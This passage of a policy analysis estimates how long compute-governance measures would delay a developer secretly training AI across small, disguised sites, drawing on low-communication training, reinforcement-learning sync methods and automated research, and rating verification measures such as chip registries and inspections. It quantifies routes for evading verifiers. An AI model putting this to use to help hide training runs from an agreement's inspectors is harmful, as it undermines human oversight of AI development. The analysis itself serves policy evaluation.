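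A hidden project would also gain less experience. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests that a developer who stops making larger training runs could later catch up only partway to where it would have been, because a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a team that had completed one of 10²⁷ the year before. Publicly known developers also earn revenue, attract researchers and learn from their users, and a hidden one does much less of this. An evader who waits for better algorithms may therefore be unable to use them efficiently at first, which the delay formula leaves out.

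### AI systems as researchers

The effects discussed so far lengthen the delay, though copying other people's work limits them. Automated research could shorten the delay. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. *The Closing Window* warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective.

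The formula from Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect if AI systems count as research staff. If AI systems multiplied an evader's research labour tenfold every year while its experimental compute stayed fixed, algorithms would improve 4.3× a year, and the delay for a 3.26× multiplier would be 9.7 months. This goes beyond what Whitfill and colleagues claim, since their main model treats experimental compute as the bottleneck. If that model is right, extra researchers, human or AI, would add little without more chips. Scher notes that the extent of this bottleneck at leading companies is not publicly established.

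A shortage of data could also limit automated research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the case in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and concludes that data shortages would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

If the evader runs its AI researchers on the hidden chips, they take capacity away from training and experiments. The loss may be small, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on only a few. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially models small enough for consumer hardware. But intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people. A verifier could, for example, check what declared data centres use their models for. This would not catch a model that an evader runs on its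 own chips, so the speed-up depends partly on whether evaders can get a model capable of doing the research.

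## Whether the penalty stays the same, and what it leaves out

The delay formula assumes that the evasion multiplier stays constant. There is little evidence for or against this assumption for training disguised inside a monitored building. It is probably wrong for training split across small sites, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Most of these researchers have lawful reasons, such as pooling the chips of data centres in different cities.

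### Better methods for slow connections

Covenant-72B, the 72.7-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, shows how quickly the methods are improving. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that about 17 groups contributed to an average round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each group trained its own copy of the model for 20 minutes, then sent the others a compressed version of the change in its parameters. Out of every 4,096 numbers, it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This reduced the data 146-fold, from 131,072 bits to 896. Each group kept the part it had not sent and added it to a later update.

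Sending and combining the updates took 70 seconds a round, a throughput penalty of 1.06×. The penalty was 1.22× for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model trained over the internet.

The learning penalty is less clear. Covenant-72B scored higher than Llama 2 70B on two of seven tests, and higher than K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one cluster, on three. Lidin and colleagues call it broadly competitive but acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different data. Each group's eight chips were together about as fast as 18 H100s, which is slightly more computing power than MIRI's proposed agreement would allow without registration.

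After this result, Rahman raised his simulator's default compression from 16× to 150×. Sending a tenth of the data has about the same effect as using a connection ten times as fast, so his cost estimates for different connection speeds also show roughly how a tenfold gain in compression would change the cost. The table applies this to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The middle column is a conversion that Rahman doesn't make.

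| Connection speed in the simulator | Equivalent compression at 100 megabits per second | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 15× | $2.79 billion |
| 100 megabits per second | 150× | $30.7 million |
| 1,000 megabits per second | 1,500× | $12.9 million |

Raising compression from 15× to 150× cuts the cost about 90-fold, but another tenfold gain would cut it only 2.4-fold. The evasion multiplier would fall from 4.3× to 2.3×. Reducing it further would be hard because compression doesn't add memory to a site, and the evader would still be overtraining a small model. The equivalence is approximate, since heavier compression loses some accuracy.

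Averaging many copies of the model is usually the largest loss in Rahman's estimates, and it has proved harder to remove. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines DiLoCo, the best-known method of training copies that rarely synchronise, and finds that the copies still combine less well because they communicate less. In *SPICE* (2026), Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues have each copy exchange a small share of its parameters with a few partners that change every round. With 32 copies, this method reached a lower loss than the other partner-to-partner methods they tested and sent less data. However, the model had 134 million parameters, over 500 times fewer than Covenant-72B.

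### The corrected delay

Suppose the multiplier shrinks exponentially, so that ln m falls by d each year. After t years the multiplier is m × e^(−dt), and algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed by g^t. The hidden run fits the evader's chips once

m × e^(−dt) / g^t = 1

Taking logarithms gives ln m = t × (ln g + d), so

delay equivalent in years = ln m / (ln g + d)

If the multiplier halves each year, d is ln 2, or 0.69. For the 4.33× penalty on splitting a 10²⁵ FLOP run, with algorithms improving 3× a year, the delay is 1.465 / (1.099 + 0.693) = 0.82 years, or 9.8 months instead of 16.0. By then the multiplier has fallen to about 2.5×, and algorithms have improved by the same factor.

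Nobody has measured d. Rahman's estimates imply roughly a halving each year if compression keeps improving tenfold a year, but that tenfold rate is based on a single jump. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Multiplier stays at 4.33× | Multiplier falls by a third each year | Multiplier halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 43.4 months | 21.7 months | 16.0 months |
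| 3× | 16.0 months | 11.7 months | 9.8 months |
| 10× | 7.6 months | 6.5 months | 5.9 months |

The correction is largest when algorithms improve slowly. The first row uses the rate Rahman assumes under an international agreement. If such an agreement slowed AI research in general but not research on low-communication training, the 43-month penalty could shrink by 27 months.

The correction can also change which design causes the longer delay. With constant multipliers, splitting a 10²⁵ FLOP run causes a delay of 16.0 months, compared with 12.9 months for a disguise that removes 69% of throughput. If only the splitting penalty halves each year, the disguise causes the longer delay. Each design therefore needs its own value of d.

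A verifier can also make d negative by tightening the rules. If the multiplier grew as fast as algorithms improved, d would equal −ln g, the denominator would be zero and the evader would never catch up. MIRI's memory limit raises the multiplier once, by 1.5× to 2×. Repeating that increase every year would soon require registering ordinary workstations.

### Runs that shrink during the wait

The penalty for splitting a run changes with the run's size, even without better communication methods. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using up to eight copies of each that synchronised every 30 steps. With eight copies, the final loss was higher than with ordinary training on the same amount of text, by 2.3% at 180 million parameters and 1.1% at 2.4 billion.

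Charles and colleagues also trained an ordinary model at each size, so interpolating between those models shows how much compute ordinary training would have needed to reach the worse loss. The multiplier is about 1.5× at 180 million parameters and 1.3× at 2.4 billion. With only two copies, the largest model did slightly better than ordinary training. Rahman's averaging loss is based on these results.

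An evader who waits needs less compute for the same capability, and so fewer sites and fewer copies. Rahman estimates that a hidden run needs 4.3× the compute of an equivalent open run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but 1.7× for an open run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An evader whose sites can perform 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years could train the larger model openly but not in hiding. If the multiplier stayed at 4.3× and algorithmic progress cut the compute requirement 3× a year, the evader would have to wait 16 months. Interpolating between Rahman's two estimates shortens the wait to about 7 months, when the open requirement has fallen to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hidden run fits.

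That estimate is crude because it relies on two simulated runs. It also assumes that better algorithms cut the compute a model needs without requiring a larger model. Still, it suggests that the 16-month figure is too high even if nobody improves low-communication training. The effect works against an evader that keeps pace with the leading developers, because its runs grow and its multiplier rises.

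### Limits that extra compute can't overcome

Some controls have no finite multiplier. Suppose a verifier limits each server rack to 100 kilobytes per second, enough to carry text to and from users, and checks the text well enough that only 1% of it could carry hidden data. A hidden training job then has 1 kilobyte per second per rack, so a 10-gigabyte update takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

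Covenant-72B synchronised more than 3,600 times. At 116 days each, that many updates would take over 1,100 years, and compressing them another hundredfold would still take more than 11 years. Extra chips wouldn't help, because the connection would already be the bottleneck.

The delay formula gives a misleading figure of 7.6 years here. That figure comes from dividing 1,100 years by the length of a 100-day run, which gives a "multiplier" of about 4,200×, and assuming progress of 3× a year. But g measures progress in reducing operations, and algorithms that reach the same loss with fewer operations don't necessarily send proportionally less data. The evader would look for a training method that needs far less communication, and the delay would be the time needed to find one. An informal guess is at least a year if AI systems aren't rapidly automating the research, but nobody has a good way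 to estimate it. Such a method may also not exist, in which case the limit would hold for as long as the verifier could enforce it.

The history of training over the internet shows how badly the formula can fail here. Epoch AI calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary methods over a 60-megabit-per-second connection would take 5,000 years, because each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days. That is about 18,000 times as long as a 100-day run, which the formula converts to roughly nine years of progress at 3× a year. But by 2023 the first DiLoCo paper had already shown a way to avoid most of that communication, and by March 2026 Covenant-72B, a ninth the size of DeepSeek-V3, had been trained over ordinary internet connections.

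### Which phase pays

Rahman's multipliers cover only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips run the model to produce attempts at tasks, and a smaller number use the scored attempts to adjust it. The chips producing attempts occasionally need an updated copy of the model but otherwise communicate little. According to Epoch AI, the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used more than 800 machines to produce attempts, and they used four times as much compute as the machines adjusting the model.

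Sending the fresh copies used to be a serious bottleneck. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a reinforcement-learning step changes the parameters so little that about 99% of them round to the same value as before in the 16-bit format used by the chips that run the model. Sending only the values that changed shrinks the copy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving chips still end up with exactly the same model.

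Miahi and Belilovsky assume 50 seconds of computing between updates. At Rahman's 100 megabits per second, a full copy would take almost 19 minutes to send, so the chips would compute for only about 4% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 23×. The reduced copy would take 11 seconds, which gives a multiplier of 1.2×. If algorithms improve 3× a year, sending the reduced copy instead of the full one cuts the delay from 34 months to about 2. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold saving across mainstream reinforcement-learning set-ups.

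The 1.2× figure assumes that one site does all the adjusting and sends the reduced copy to one other site. If several sites share the adjusting, Miahi and Belilovsky's best method sends 1.77 gigabytes per update, which gives a multiplier of 3.8× under the same assumptions. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) warns that synchronisation can still take a long time over slow long-distance links when many machines share one connection. If 20 sites each received the reduced copy separately over the same 100-megabit line, the multiplier would be about 5.5×.

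It is also unclear whether spreading out the training makes models worse. Miahi and Belilovsky tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, but they couldn't tell whether spreading out the training was the cause. Belilovsky is also a co-author of *Covenant-72B* and *SPICE*, so much of the recent evidence for falling penalties comes from one circle of researchers.

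Reinforcement learning can also add more capability per FLOP than further pretraining. Epoch AI and policy researchers at Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version trained to reason. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining. The compute comparison is a guess, and o1-high also uses more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Both results are early, and later rounds of reinforcement learning may bring smaller gains.

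A penalty measured only on pretraining can overstate the delay. If pretraining has a multiplier of 4.3× and reinforcement learning 1.2×, the weighted average gives a delay of 15.2 months when pretraining takes 90% of an open run's compute and 11.1 months when it takes half. An evader who starts from a published open model skips pretraining. MIRI's proposed agreement tries to cover this case by banning fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP, but a single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, working at 40% of peak speed, would reach that limit in about six months without any splitting.

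### Buying back the penalty

An evader with money can use more chips instead of waiting. Within a single facility, the number of chips needed rises in proportion to the multiplier. Splitting a run across sites is less favourable because each added site makes the others less efficient.

The model from Rahman's $30.7 million network is a factor of 1.56 in compute behind an open 10²⁵ FLOP run, which equals 4.9 months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. Closing that gap with hardware would cost an extra $60 million to $410 million. A state might consider that a cheap way to avoid waiting about five months, but a small company could not afford it.

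For rich evaders, the number of chips they can obtain unnoticed matters more than the price. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need, and therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

Using more hardware also makes discovery more likely. Scaling up from the 10²⁵ run to the size of Llama 3.1-405B increases the network from 34 sites to 625. If each site had a 1% chance of being discovered, the larger network would have about a 0.2% chance of staying completely hidden.

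### What a figure in months omits

The memory limit adds 50% to the compute needed for a 10²⁵ run, which is equivalent to 4.4 months of algorithmic progress at 3× a year. Counting only compute leaves out the extra risk of discovery from running about five times as many sites.

Rahman rates six measures by their effectiveness and by their burden on people who aren't hiding anything. The table adds how many months of algorithmic progress each would be worth, assuming progress of 3× a year. For the bandwidth cap, the number of months is based on the 90-fold increase in sites when the connection slows from 100 to 10 megabits per second.

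| Measure | Months from lost compute | Effective against companies and other non-state groups | Effective against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping bandwidth | 45 to 49 | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | None | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | None directly | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | None | High | Low | Very low |
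| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | 4.4 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | None | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. A government that ranked the measures by months alone would choose the bandwidth cap, which he rejects, and would see no value in whistleblower programmes or inspections. The registry is a partial exception, because its effect could be expressed as a hidden share if someone measured the fraction of chips it misses.

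These measures also depend on each other. The memory limit adds only a few months by itself, but it makes whistleblower programmes more effective by forcing an evader to employ more staff. Those programmes need no new hardware. Rahman's model for them is a US securities programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, though he acknowledges that one country's programme can't easily reach insiders working for a foreign state.

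The evasion multiplier measures only the evader's losses. Lawful developers use the same low-communication methods, so a rule against evaders can affect them too. Kryś and colleagues estimated that start-ups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. They suggest that such training could use private data without moving it to a central developer, and could make control of AI less concentrated. They also warn that a run spread across a network with no central coordinator may have no obvious point at which to stop it. Two hidden runs with the same delay could therefore pose different risks after discovery, because one may be harder to stop.

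The delay also depends on which capability the evader wants. With the same limit of 16 H100s per site, the compute multiplier is 1.3× for a 10²⁴ FLOP run and about 10.5× at GPT-4's scale. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, these multipliers convert to delays of 2.7 and 25.7 months. If a model from a 10²⁴ FLOP run is already dangerous, the limit delays the evader by less than three months, after which a hidden run needs only as much compute as an open run needs today. An evader who has to match the leading developers faces a larger penalty with each generation of models.
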